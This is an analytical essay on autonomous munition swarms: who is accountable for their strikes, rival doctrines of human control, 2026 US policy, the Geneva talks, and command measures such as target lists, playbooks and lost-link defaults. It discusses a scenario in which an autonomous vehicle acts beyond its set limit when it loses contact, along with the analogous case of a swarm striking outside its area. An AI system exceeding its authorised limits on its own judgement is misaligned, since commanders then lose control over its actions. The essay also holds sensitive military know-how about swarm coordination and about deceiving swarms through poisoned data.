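In a July 2026 Lieber Institute article on swarms and accountability, Burak Oktenli argues that much of the question of who answers for a strike is settled before launch. The people who choose how the munitions' readings combine into a joint action also determine where investigators can later find a human decision, Oktenli writes, because a commander "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required."

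Oktenli describes three patterns in the war in Ukraine. In the first, a small group attacks only when each drone's own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli says small Ukrainian teams worked roughly this way early in the war, and that responsibility is fairly easy to trace because people confirmed the targets and left a record. In the second, a large group succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, whatever happens to the rest. Responsibility spreads over the whole operation, and no single drone's conduct shows whether the attack was lawful. In the third, a leader coordinates and the others follow, as analysts have described some Russian long-range strikes. The decision is easier to find here, but anyone who deceives the leader also deceives all the followers.

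The truck example shows how much the patterns matter. If all three munitions had to classify C as military before one could attack, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from one in fifty to one in 125,000, but only if their errors were independent. If the swarm had a leader, investigators would examine how the leader labeled C and who set its parameters. If destroying two of the three apparent targets counted as success, the swarm could destroy A and C and report a successful mission.

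However, the unanimous pattern is traceable only because people confirmed the targets. If three munitions attack because each calculates a probability above 90%, the log contains three agreeing numbers but no record of a person judging that C was military. If a person must approve each strike, even a swarm with a leader leaves a clear decision to examine. Where a person must approve something seems to matter more than how the machines combine their readings.

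A swarm's design determines where responsibility lies for decisions during the flight, since investigators can't find an approval step that the software never had. But it doesn't settle all responsibility, because every swarm still has a launch decision, and commanders may be able to add an approval step or narrow the bounds for a particular mission. Oktenli proposes that the legal review identify where human judgement enters in each mode of operation. This would be especially useful for a swarm that changes its coordination after jamming, because a person might have approved strikes made before the change but not those made after it.

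### What a record can prove

Oktenli also wants every swarm to keep a tamper-evident log, which shows whether anyone has altered it. A common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes "military truck, 93%" to "99%", the code for that entry no longer matches, and neither do the ones after it. A person who controlled every copy could alter an entry and recalculate the codes, so a separate organisation needs to hold at least the latest code.

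For the strike on C, a good record would show when the software first labelled the truck as military, with what confidence, and based on which features. It would also show whether the munitions' sensors agreed and whether the label switched back and forth before it settled. It would include the report that A was destroyed and the comparison that sent munition 3 to C. Investigators could then establish that reallocation caused the diversion and that nobody approved it. If the label had changed four times in ten seconds, they could ask the commander and the engineers why the bounds still allowed a strike.

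The record can't show that C was a military truck. The codes protect entries from later changes, but they protect a false reading as well as a true one. Suppose the enemy spends weeks fitting military radio transmitters to civilian trucks, until the swarm's shared database associates that truck model with military traffic. Every munition then labels C as military with high confidence, the sensors agree, all the codes match, and nothing in the log reveals the deception. Oktenli therefore treats the integrity of the incoming data as a separate obligation, which armies can more easily forget.

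To find out what C was, investigators need evidence from outside the swarm, such as the wreck, satellite images and testimony from people who knew the driver. This may be hard to get during a war. Critics already accuse internal military investigations of favoring military sources over civilian ones, and a detailed log could make that worse if investigators trust a 93% label more than the driver's family. External investigators may never see the log. Unless the UN Security Council has issued a binding decision, they depend on the attacking state's willingness to share it.

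A log from the munitions also contains little about what people knew. A case against the commander would draw on evidence of who read the test report, who changed the hit probability, and who estimated the traffic. At the Geneva talks in 2018, Britain called for an auditable trail of who decides to field a weapon and how they assess whether it suits a particular operation. Such a trail could show whether the commander ever received the figure of one in fifty.

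## What human role do states and their critics demand?

A log can record who approved a strike only if someone had to approve it. Governments and campaigners disagree about when approval should be required. Supporters of meaningful human control want people to understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Advocates of meaningful human command argue that responsibility can rest on orders and limits set in advance, without constant direct control.

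### Meaningful human control

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. This worries the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups. The Red Cross warns that when people struggle to predict and limit a weapon's effects, they also struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians. A commander needs to foresee those effects to judge an attack beforehand, and must be able to stop the attack to correct a bad judgement afterwards.

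The earlier example of the misidentified truck supports this argument, because a supervisor who saw the error in time could have saved the driver by taking the truck off the list.

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the idea, list four elements that earlier reviews found in most versions of it. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to change, stop or redirect the weapon, and enough time to do so. Designers and testers must make the weapon predictable and reliable. A system of accountability must cover the weapon from design to retirement.

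None of these elements requires a person to approve every strike or steer every munition. The second element is still hard to meet with a swarm, because if it makes 20 strikes in a minute, one supervisor could check only six of them. The means of intervention must also work on the whole swarm, because when the operator recalls one munition, another may take over its target.

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict the rest, as Anews reported in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots has similar demands, and would prohibit any autonomous weapon that people can't meaningfully control.

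The ban's scope depends on what "unpredictable" means. If it refers to the engagement pattern, the ban would cover almost every swarm that can reassign its munitions, because reassignment depends on hits and misses that haven't happened yet. If it refers to the effects, a swarm limited to six verified trucks on an empty road could be lawful, regardless of which munition strikes which truck. The Red Cross's concern with effects suggests the second reading. But the same swarm could then be predictable on the empty road and unpredictable in a town, so a ban on certain weapons would also have to regulate where and how people use them.

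The ban on targeting people is clearer, though its scope is odd. A swarm that recognises military trucks will kill their drivers, but would presumably be restricted rather than banned because it selects vehicles. A swarm that picks out infantry by itself would be illegal even if an operator could stop it at any moment.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

American policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapon designs to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

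The best argument for "appropriate" is that the right amount of human judgement varies with the situation. A warship facing 20 incoming missiles has seconds to respond, and its targets are missiles. A swarm searching a town for vehicles puts more civilians at risk and can often wait. A rule strict enough to protect those civilians might leave the ship defenceless, and loosening it to suit the ship would give them little protection.

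The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks if they engage only objects. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, training for commanders and operators, and controls that show clearly what the person must do and what the machine will do. Much of the human judgement therefore comes before launch, when people have time for it.

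Critics can fairly reply that "appropriate" sets no minimum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A weapon also only has to *allow* appropriate judgement, which is weaker than requiring a person to exercise it at a particular moment.

The directive is more specific about intervention after launch. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But these provisions don't require a radio link that works until impact. A munition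 that ends its attack by itself at the edge of its area would seem to satisfy the rule about limits.

The directive's statement of policy and list of responsibilities don't mention swarms, but some of their provisions affect swarms. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. Adding a coordination application to an approved autonomous munition would probably require a new review. It's less clear whether raising the estimated hit probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would, even though that change alone made the civilian truck a planned target.

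The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons leaves a larger gap. These weapons may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and they need no senior review if they have no autonomous mode. A swarm designed to attack only such groups could qualify for the exemption, even if its software decides which four of six trucks to destroy. It would still undergo testing and legal review, but the three senior officials might never examine its coordination rule.

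*Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, suggests treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Reviewers would then have to examine the coordination rule as well as the munition. The drawback is that software helping headquarters staff choose targets might need a weapons review too.

The directive's 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, described a weapon that needs no further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 version shortens this to "an operator". Dropping "human" probably does not make a lead munition the operator of its followers, because the directive refers to trained operators and human judgement.

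### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to build a machine that acts by itself and then supervise it constantly. Constant supervision slows the attack and needs a communications link that the enemy can jam or exploit. Armed forces already have a way to give subordinates freedom without giving up responsibility, called mission command. It grew out of Prussian practice some 150 years ago and is now NATO's official command philosophy. The commander explains the purpose, sets the limits and accepts some risk, and the subordinate decides how to carry out the task.

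The proposal extends this relationship to machines. It shares a name with Devitt's advance control directives but builds on existing military doctrine. Its main strength is that it covers what happens when the link fails, which is likely in any attack on a capable enemy. It also requires the commander to decide the important questions before launch. A commander with ten minutes for the order may judge better than an operator with three seconds per strike.

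This position also comes closest to addressing groups. A machine that receives a mission may delegate parts of it to other machines. In a swarm, a lead munition might assign a battery's launchers to one squad and its radar to another, as in the hierarchical model described earlier. Hepworth and colleagues don't explain how the machine would pass on the commander's limits along with the tasks. If the commander has excluded a row of houses and the lead munition passes on only the type of target, the squad could attack a target among those houses without the commander's permission.

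The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences keep aircraft away, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must report this and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, detects that its message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it.

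Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate. That's convincing for an ambulance. The equivalent in an attack would be a swarm that finds its targets just outside the permitted area, can't reach the commander, and strikes because destroying them was the purpose of the order. Directive 3000.09 instead requires the weapon to stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Hepworth and colleagues don't propose such an attack, but they say the concept covers autonomous weapons. For those, commanders would need to distinguish the limits a machine may stretch from those it may never cross.

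The evidence for the concept is also thin. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker concluded that mutual trust, one of mission command's principles, doesn't apply to machines, and gave mixed verdicts on shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They base this on a story they wrote, in which they decided how well the vehicle understood its orders. They admit that researchers can't yet define or measure a machine's understanding.

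They also say that a chain of human responsibility always exists, and they place accountability partly with the military unit as a whole. In the earlier example, people made decisions all along the chain that led to the civilian driver's death, but each of them might have had a defence in a criminal court.

### Where the positions part

The table applies the three positions to one swarm under different conditions. None of the texts has a rule for these exact cases, so the entries are inferences from their general rules.

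| Attack | Meaningful human control | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six verified trucks; software allocates; an operator can remove a target | Acceptable if the operator has enough time | Acceptable, possibly without senior review | Acceptable |
| Any military vehicle in an area; working link; 20 strikes in a minute | Doubtful, because the operator can't follow most strikes | Possible after senior review | Acceptable if the order sets suitable limits |
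| The same order after jamming cuts the link | Unacceptable unless the swarm stops | Possible within the set time and area | Acceptable, and a main reason for the concept |
| No link, and the only target is just outside the area | Unacceptable | The swarm must stop or ask | Unclear |

The positions on approving a class of targets are closer than their slogans suggest. Supporters of human control can accept a description such as "air-defence launchers in this box" if the software is reliable and the box is small and well understood. The American directive can also permit it. The sharpest disagreement is over target descriptions that cover people, which the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would rule out.

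When the targets are vehicles, the target description alone isn't enough to judge whether a commander's approval is meaningful. Approving attacks on "military vehicles" in a large area full of civilian traffic carries very different risks from approving them on a short stretch of road.

The disagreement about intervention is harder to resolve, because a link lets a supervisor prevent errors but also gives the enemy a way to stop the attack. Suppose the swarm flies over the earlier stretch of road with ten civilian vehicles. In 18% of attacks, the software mislabels at least one vehicle, and the swarm attacks every vehicle the software mislabels. The enemy cuts the link in 40 attacks out of 100. When the link works, a supervisor prevents the mistaken strikes half the time.

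| Rule | Attacks that go ahead, out of 100 | Attacks that strike a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm must stop if it loses the link | 60 | 5.5 |
| The swarm may continue without the link | 100 | 12.8 |
| It may continue, but only on a shorter stretch with two civilian vehicles | 100 | 2.8 |

Requiring a link prevents about seven attacks on civilian vehicles but loses 40 missions. The shorter stretch does better on both measures, which favours the command position. But the jamming and supervision figures are invented, and the shorter stretch may also contain fewer military targets.

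Bounds are also only as good as the information used to set them. If a column of refugees has moved onto the road since the staff counted two vehicles, limiting the attack to a shorter stretch does little to protect them. A supervisor with a working link might see the column and stop the attack. The link is most valuable when the commander's forecast is wrong, which the commander can't know beforehand.

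### American policy in 2026

American doctrine has moved towards a smaller human role. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions, and envisages a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

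These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they don't authorize fielding a particular weapon. The document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement about current practice is compatible with the chapter, which describes a possible future.

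The doctrine's most important sentence for swarms, in an appendix, states that "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tool they use. In a self-allocating swarm, software may set the timing of each strike and, when munitions are scarce, the priorities too. A commander can reasonably answer for these if the order contains a ranking and a time window. Otherwise, the doctrine holds the commander responsible for choices that the software made.

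On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That goal is compatible with all three positions, because a swarm can respect the chain of command by requesting approval before each strike or by following an order it received an hour earlier.

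A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that allies might respond by restricting American bases or overflights, which would give enemies a reason to provoke such accidents by deceiving hastily fielded weapons. He asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent such manipulation and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

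The letter doesn't mention swarms, but its point about deception applies especially to munitions that share a database, because an enemy who corrupts the database can mislead them all at once. Gallego wrote the letter before any revision existed, so it is an argument against haste, not evidence that the new text would be weak.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a revised directive since then, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

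Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Small Wars Journal reports that the June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. Companies that want stricter human control than the government does may therefore have limited power to insist on it.

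How far the Pentagon follows its own guidance is a separate problem. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that manages education on the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

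The sample is small: ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons. The findings still matter for swarms because monitoring after deployment is how an army would discover if its munitions were repeatedly diverting to the same kind of civilian truck.

### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill keeps the phrase but adds requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's summary. Human operators must be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene or terminate. The weapons must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send their controllers enough data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and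 near misses.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so a future defense secretary couldn't simply drop it. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two thirds.

The association's account doesn't mention swarms, and some of the requirements are hard to apply to them. Nobody can usefully take manual control of 20 munitions at once. For a swarm, the fail-safe would have to be a command to the whole group, such as an order to enter a holding pattern. Supervision is also difficult to reconcile with an attack under radio silence, unless the law allows supervision to end at some point after launch.

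The duty to keep records could do more to change how engineers design swarms. Swarms with a central planner could meet it fairly easily. Emergent coordination leaves no list of assignments, so a strict version of the duty might rule out such coordination or require each munition to transmit its own record before impact. The repository would be useful here too, if near misses include cases where a munition turned towards a civilian vehicle and was diverted in time.

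The committee finished this draft on 10 June. It becomes law only if both chambers of Congress pass the same bill and the president signs it, and its provisions can change or disappear along the way, so they are best read as what the committee wanted. The draft also called for a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that in December the Pentagon was still setting up its own Autonomous Warfare Command.

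### China, Britain, Ukraine and Russia

In 2018, China supported a legal ban on autonomous weapons, but only on those meeting conditions that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A swarm with a working abort command would therefore fall outside the ban, even if its software chose every target and nobody had time to use the command. Supporters of meaningful human control also ask whether the operator has the time and information to use such a command.

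British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this wording allows the human role to vary, and it leaves open whether approving a type of target is enough.

Reports from the war between Ukraine and Russia show more about the two countries' practice than about their policy. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a claim, published in June 2026, that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets without a human in the loop. According to the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Stop Killer Robots would ban such a weapon because it targets people.

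The claim comes from a developer. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that the drones coordinated, because ten drones can each find a target without dividing the targets among themselves. It also doesn't show that Ukraine's government approves of such attacks in general, just as the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia doesn't show what Russian rules permit. It does suggest that forces under heavy jamming will be tempted to let weapons continue after the link fails, whatever their diplomats say about control.

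### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Most of the discussion takes place in a group of government experts. By 2025 the group had replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The newer phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the critics' term, which may help diplomats agree without deciding whether anyone must be able to intervene.

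In September 2026 the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The convention's review conference, which was supposed to decide what came next, closed on 21 November after giving the experts another two years. They are to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and recommend its legal form in 2028.

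Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are reasonable, because the states agreed to write a text without agreeing that it would be binding.

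Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Accounts differ on who stopped them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the same three and adds that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. Anews says the opponents "reportedly" included the United States and Russia. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relies on the Associated Press, attributes the charge against those two countries to campaigners.

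All four accounts name the United States and Russia, so their opposition is well supported, even though one account attributes the accusation to campaigners. The evidence for Israel's opposition comes from two reports that may share a source. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal, and we can't tell from the outcome which country's opposition was decisive.

Published descriptions of the experts' text don't mention groups of weapons. The future instrument will probably need to define an autonomous weapon, and states still haven't agreed on a definition. If the definition covers only a machine that selects its own target, it might exclude a swarm attacking six trucks from an approved list, even though software decides which trucks survive and when each strike lands. If the definition also covers allocation and timing, it might include Brimstone missiles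 that follow a fixed firing order. Diplomats could avoid both results by regulating allocation and timing only when they change the risk to civilians, for example when a delayed strike hits a truck beside a row of houses.

Supporters of a treaty could also take it to the UN General Assembly, where one state can't block a majority. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 have no vote in its decisions. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention for a similar reason, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set strict rules on human control, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out, which might include some of the leading developers of munition swarms.

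## How could command be organised around a swarm?

Whatever states agree in Geneva, officers and engineers have to turn human control into orders, software and staff posts. They can limit a swarm's area, time, target types and number of strikes, or replace a description of targets with a list of approved objects. They can also restrict the swarm to tested plays, release its munitions in stages, divide them among several supervisors, and decide in advance what happens if contact is lost. Each measure guards against a particular kind of failure but reduces what the swarm can do.

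### Bounds and lists

Tight limits on where and when a swarm may attack reduce the civilian traffic that its software can mislabel, but they also prevent it from attacking some real targets. A launcher that moves 50 metres outside the permitted area escapes, and an enemy who works out where the area ends can park just beyond it.

A limit on the type of target depends on the recognition software, but a limit on the number of strikes works even when recognition fails. In the large area discussed earlier, the software labels about 14 vehicles as targets, of which six are military trucks and eight are civilian. A swarm of 20 munitions could attack all 14, while a limit of six strikes would spare at least eight of them. Fewer civilian vehicles would be hit under the limit, but if the swarm picked its six targets at random, the chance of hitting no civilian vehicles would be one in 3,003.

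A list of approved objects deals with the mislabelling directly. In the example with three munitions, munition 3 becomes free when munition 1 destroys vehicle A. It can then add 1.5 points at vehicle B or, by the software's count, 2 at the civilian truck C. If the order allows a freed munition to go only to the approved objects A and B, it goes to B and C is safe. The limit lowers the software's score by 0.5 in that branch, but only because the software wrongly counts 2 points for attacking C. The table compares the list with other rules for the same three munitions.

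| Rule | Chance of an attack on C | Expected value destroyed, as the software counts it | Expected value destroyed at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reallocation | 50% | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| No reallocation | 0% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Reallocation only to A and B | 0% | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| A person reviews each diversion to C and stops half of them; a stopped munition goes to B | 25% | 11.38 | 10.88 |
| Two separate groups: munitions 1 and 3 for A, munition 2 for B | 0% | 10.5 | 10.5 |

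Using the list protects the truck and also does the most military damage, because munition 3 can help at B once A is gone. If C were a military truck that the staff had missed, however, the list would spare a real target. On military value alone, a freed munition should go to an unlisted vehicle only if such labels are right at least three times in four, since 0.75 × 2 is 1.5. In the large area, six of the 14 labels are right, or 43%. The comparison of military value also leaves out the people in the civilian vehicles.

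Someone has to find and verify every object on the list before launch, which takes time and reconnaissance. The munitions must also tell one object from another when they arrive. A list of positions works for a radar or a parked launcher, but a truck may have driven off and another taken its place. For moving targets, a person may need to confirm each object again shortly before the strike.

### Plays and the Golden Horde trials

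Bounds and lists restrict what a swarm may attack, and plays restrict how its members may act together. The US Air Force flew munitions with a playbook in its Golden Horde programme. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fitted Boeing's Small Diameter Bomb, a glide bomb, with a radio, a processor and a seeker that detects satellite-navigation jammers. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* calls the use of a playbook "play calling".

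Before each flight, a mission planner loaded the rules of engagement and the playbook. Within those limits, the bombs could identify the highest-priority targets, divide them among themselves and time their strikes. They could also select a play, since the laboratory describes the playbook as offering "a choice of plays from which the weapons can choose" (quoted in Keller, 2021, *An Air Force F-16 just fired off a pair of swarming munitions*). They could not invent a play or attack anything outside the targets and target groups that a person had selected during planning. The rules also specified what the bombs should do if they found no acceptable option.

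An F-16 dropped two of the bombs on 15 December 2020. According to AFRL (2021), they linked up, detected a jammer, and used preloaded rules to determine that it was not the most important target. They then identified the two highest-priority targets but hit neither. Someone had loaded the wrong software, so instructions from the part that chose the targets never reached the part that steered. Both bombs fell on a fail-safe location, so the flight accidentally tested that default as well as the coordination.

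Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* reports that the system only selects from set plays and "cannot violate" its rules of engagement. This is true only if the right rules and software are loaded. The error in December left the bombs without new target locations, which was harmless. An error in the target list or the rules could have sent them to the wrong place even if every play worked as designed.

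The team corrected the fault, tested the new software in simulations connected to real hardware, and dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. AFRL (2021) reports that this time the bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, assigned themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times. These bombs are the most similar of the systems described so far to the three munitions in the example, because they evaluated targets as well as dividing them among themselves.

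In the last flight, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands in New Mexico. While the bombs were in flight, a ground station joined their radio network and sent them a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021). Two bombs then hit a single target together, while two others hit separate targets at coordinated times. The timing software handled the new arrangement without changes. For command, the message from the ground matters more than the timing because it lets people replace a target after release, at least while the link works.

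In its first release, the laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous because of the rules of engagement and the approved plays. That is a weak reason, because a fully autonomous weapon could have both. In the fact sheet, the laboratory called them semi-autonomous because a human selects the targets or target groups, which matches the definition in Directive 3000.09.

The target that appeared in February doesn't quite fit the label. If planners had already selected that object and only the timing of its appearance was new, a person had still chosen it. If the bombs matched it to a general description, they came closer to choosing it themselves. The release doesn't specify which happened.

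*Autonomous collaborative weapons*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, raises the possibility that later systems might adapt plays in ways that operators did not anticipate. It also reports the laboratory's claim that Golden Horde used no AI or machine learning to select or change targets, so the worry applies more to successors than to these bombs. TWZ's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* raises a more concrete possibility, that the technology could let aircraft launch weapons into a general area without identifying targets first. In that case, the playbook could stay the same, and replacing the list of targets with a broad description would be enough to make the bombs autonomous.

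Plays make group behaviour easier to test, but the number of combinations still grows as plays are added. A book of six plays allows 30 different switches from one play to another, and a book of 12 allows 132. A swarm may also meet a situation for which it has no play, and an enemy who has watched several attacks may learn what triggers each play. The fact sheet compares the method to football, where a team can change the play after reading its opponent. In a swarm, software makes that change instead of a person, so people make their decision earlier, when they write the conditions for it.

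The evidence from Golden Horde is encouraging but limited to 12 bombs in three flights. It comes mainly from the laboratory's own releases, none of which mentions civilian lookalikes among the targets. The Air Force cancelled a planned version for decoy missiles. General Arnold Bunch, who led its materiel command, said the technology would not move directly into a funded acquisition programme, according to Defense News (2021). The collaborative bombs were never meant to become operational weapons. The work moved into the Colosseum, a simulation environment with digital copies of weapons, partly because live tests are expensive.

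### A human decision between stages

An early version of the Golden Horde concept required a person to approve each reallocation. DSIAC's *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic “Golden Horde” on Adversaries* describes three missiles approaching one target. After the first destroys it, the other two check a list of alternate targets, calculate which ones they can reach, and recommend a switch, which a human controller approves or refuses. The laboratory's account of the February flight describes bombs that assigned themselves to targets and doesn't mention any such approval.

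This arrangement combines a list with release in stages, and the two protect against different mistakes. The list keeps munition 3 away from C even if the controller is distracted. The human decision helps when the list is out of date, for instance because an ambulance has stopped beside B.

Attacking in stages helps most against errors that all the munitions share. In the earlier example, the ten munitions with one recognition model and one picture all err together in 5% of missions, so they attack an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles per mission. If five go first, and a supervisor who checks the results always recognises the mistake and stops the rest, the average falls to 0.25. If only one goes first, it falls to 0.05. A real supervisor would do worse, because smoke may hide the vehicle and a burning civilian truck looks much like a burning military one.

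Attacking in stages takes longer and gives up some surprise. Suppose 20 munitions strike in four stages of five, and the supervisor spends ten seconds checking each target before releasing the next stage. Even if the supervisor checks new targets while earlier munitions are still striking, the attack takes about three and a half minutes from the first check to the last strike, instead of one minute. The enemy's surviving trucks can use that time to scatter or open fire. Munitions held back also need fuel to circle, and glide bombs can't circle. Stages therefore suit loitering munitions and targets that can't move far.

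### Smaller groups

Dividing the swarm among several supervisors addresses the shortage of human attention, since four people with five munitions each can check the 20 targets that overwhelm one person. Small groups are also easier to test. Five munitions have only 1,024 possible patterns of working and broken links between them, while for 20 munitions the number of patterns has 58 digits.

Dividing the swarm can reduce the expected damage, as the last row of the table above shows. If munitions 1 and 3 belong to one group and munition 2 to another, munition 3 can't help at B after A is gone, and the expected damage to A and B drops from 11.25 to 10.5. The groups also need a clear border, or two of them may attack the same truck while each leaves another truck to its neighbour. Dividing the swarm doesn't prevent errors caused by shared software. If all four groups misjudge the same kind of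 vehicle, each supervisor sees only a quarter of the evidence, so the supervisors need a way to warn one another.

### When contact is lost

Every swarm needs instructions for what to do if it loses contact with its supervisor. The munitions might continue within their set limits, circle until contact returns, or fly to a place where they can crash harmlessly. The Golden Horde bombs had a fail-safe location because a glide bomb cannot circle or return to base. Someone has to check such a location as carefully as a target, since a field that is empty during planning may have people in it an hour later.

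It is sensible to let a munition do less when it loses contact, since for a munition that is usually the harmless choice. In the ambulance story by Hepworth and colleagues, the machine instead gets more freedom when contact is lost, which they call a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy".

But if every munition breaks off its attack as soon as the link fails, an enemy with a jammer can defeat the attack. One compromise would let each munition finish the strike a person has already approved, but forbid it to switch targets. In the example, this rule lowers the expected damage to A and B from 11.25 to 10.5 and still protects C. The approval should expire after a few minutes, because the street around the target can change.

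Engineers also have to specify the loss of which link triggers the default, because a munition may lose contact with the supervisor but not with its neighbours, or the reverse. If munition 2 goes into its default without signalling the others, their plan may still assign it to attack B. The safest rule for one munition can then leave a gap in the group's plan, so testers need to try the default with some munitions in contact and others out of contact.

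### Directives written in advance

Commanders could put such choices into the advance control directives that Devitt proposes. The chapter describes the parts of the process separately, and they fit together roughly as follows.

1. A team gathers, made up of the commander, legal advisers, decision scientists, and experts in simulation, technology and operations.
2. The team runs the system through simulated missions, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones. For a swarm, it also studies how the results vary under different risks.
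3. The team sets out which actions the system may take, what triggers each one, and what it must not do.
4. The commanding officer signs the directive and needs a detailed knowledge of the system. The higher commander needs only a good summary of the main decision points, but accepts ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
5. During the mission, the system compares its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and acts within them. It keeps a record and hands it over when contact returns.
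6. The team uses what it has learned to update the simulations and the next directive.

Devitt suggests nine items for the directive. It would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the expected terrain and weather, the authorised missions and their limits, and the legal framework. It would state the commander's goals and the risks the commander will accept, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any troops nearby. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and records.

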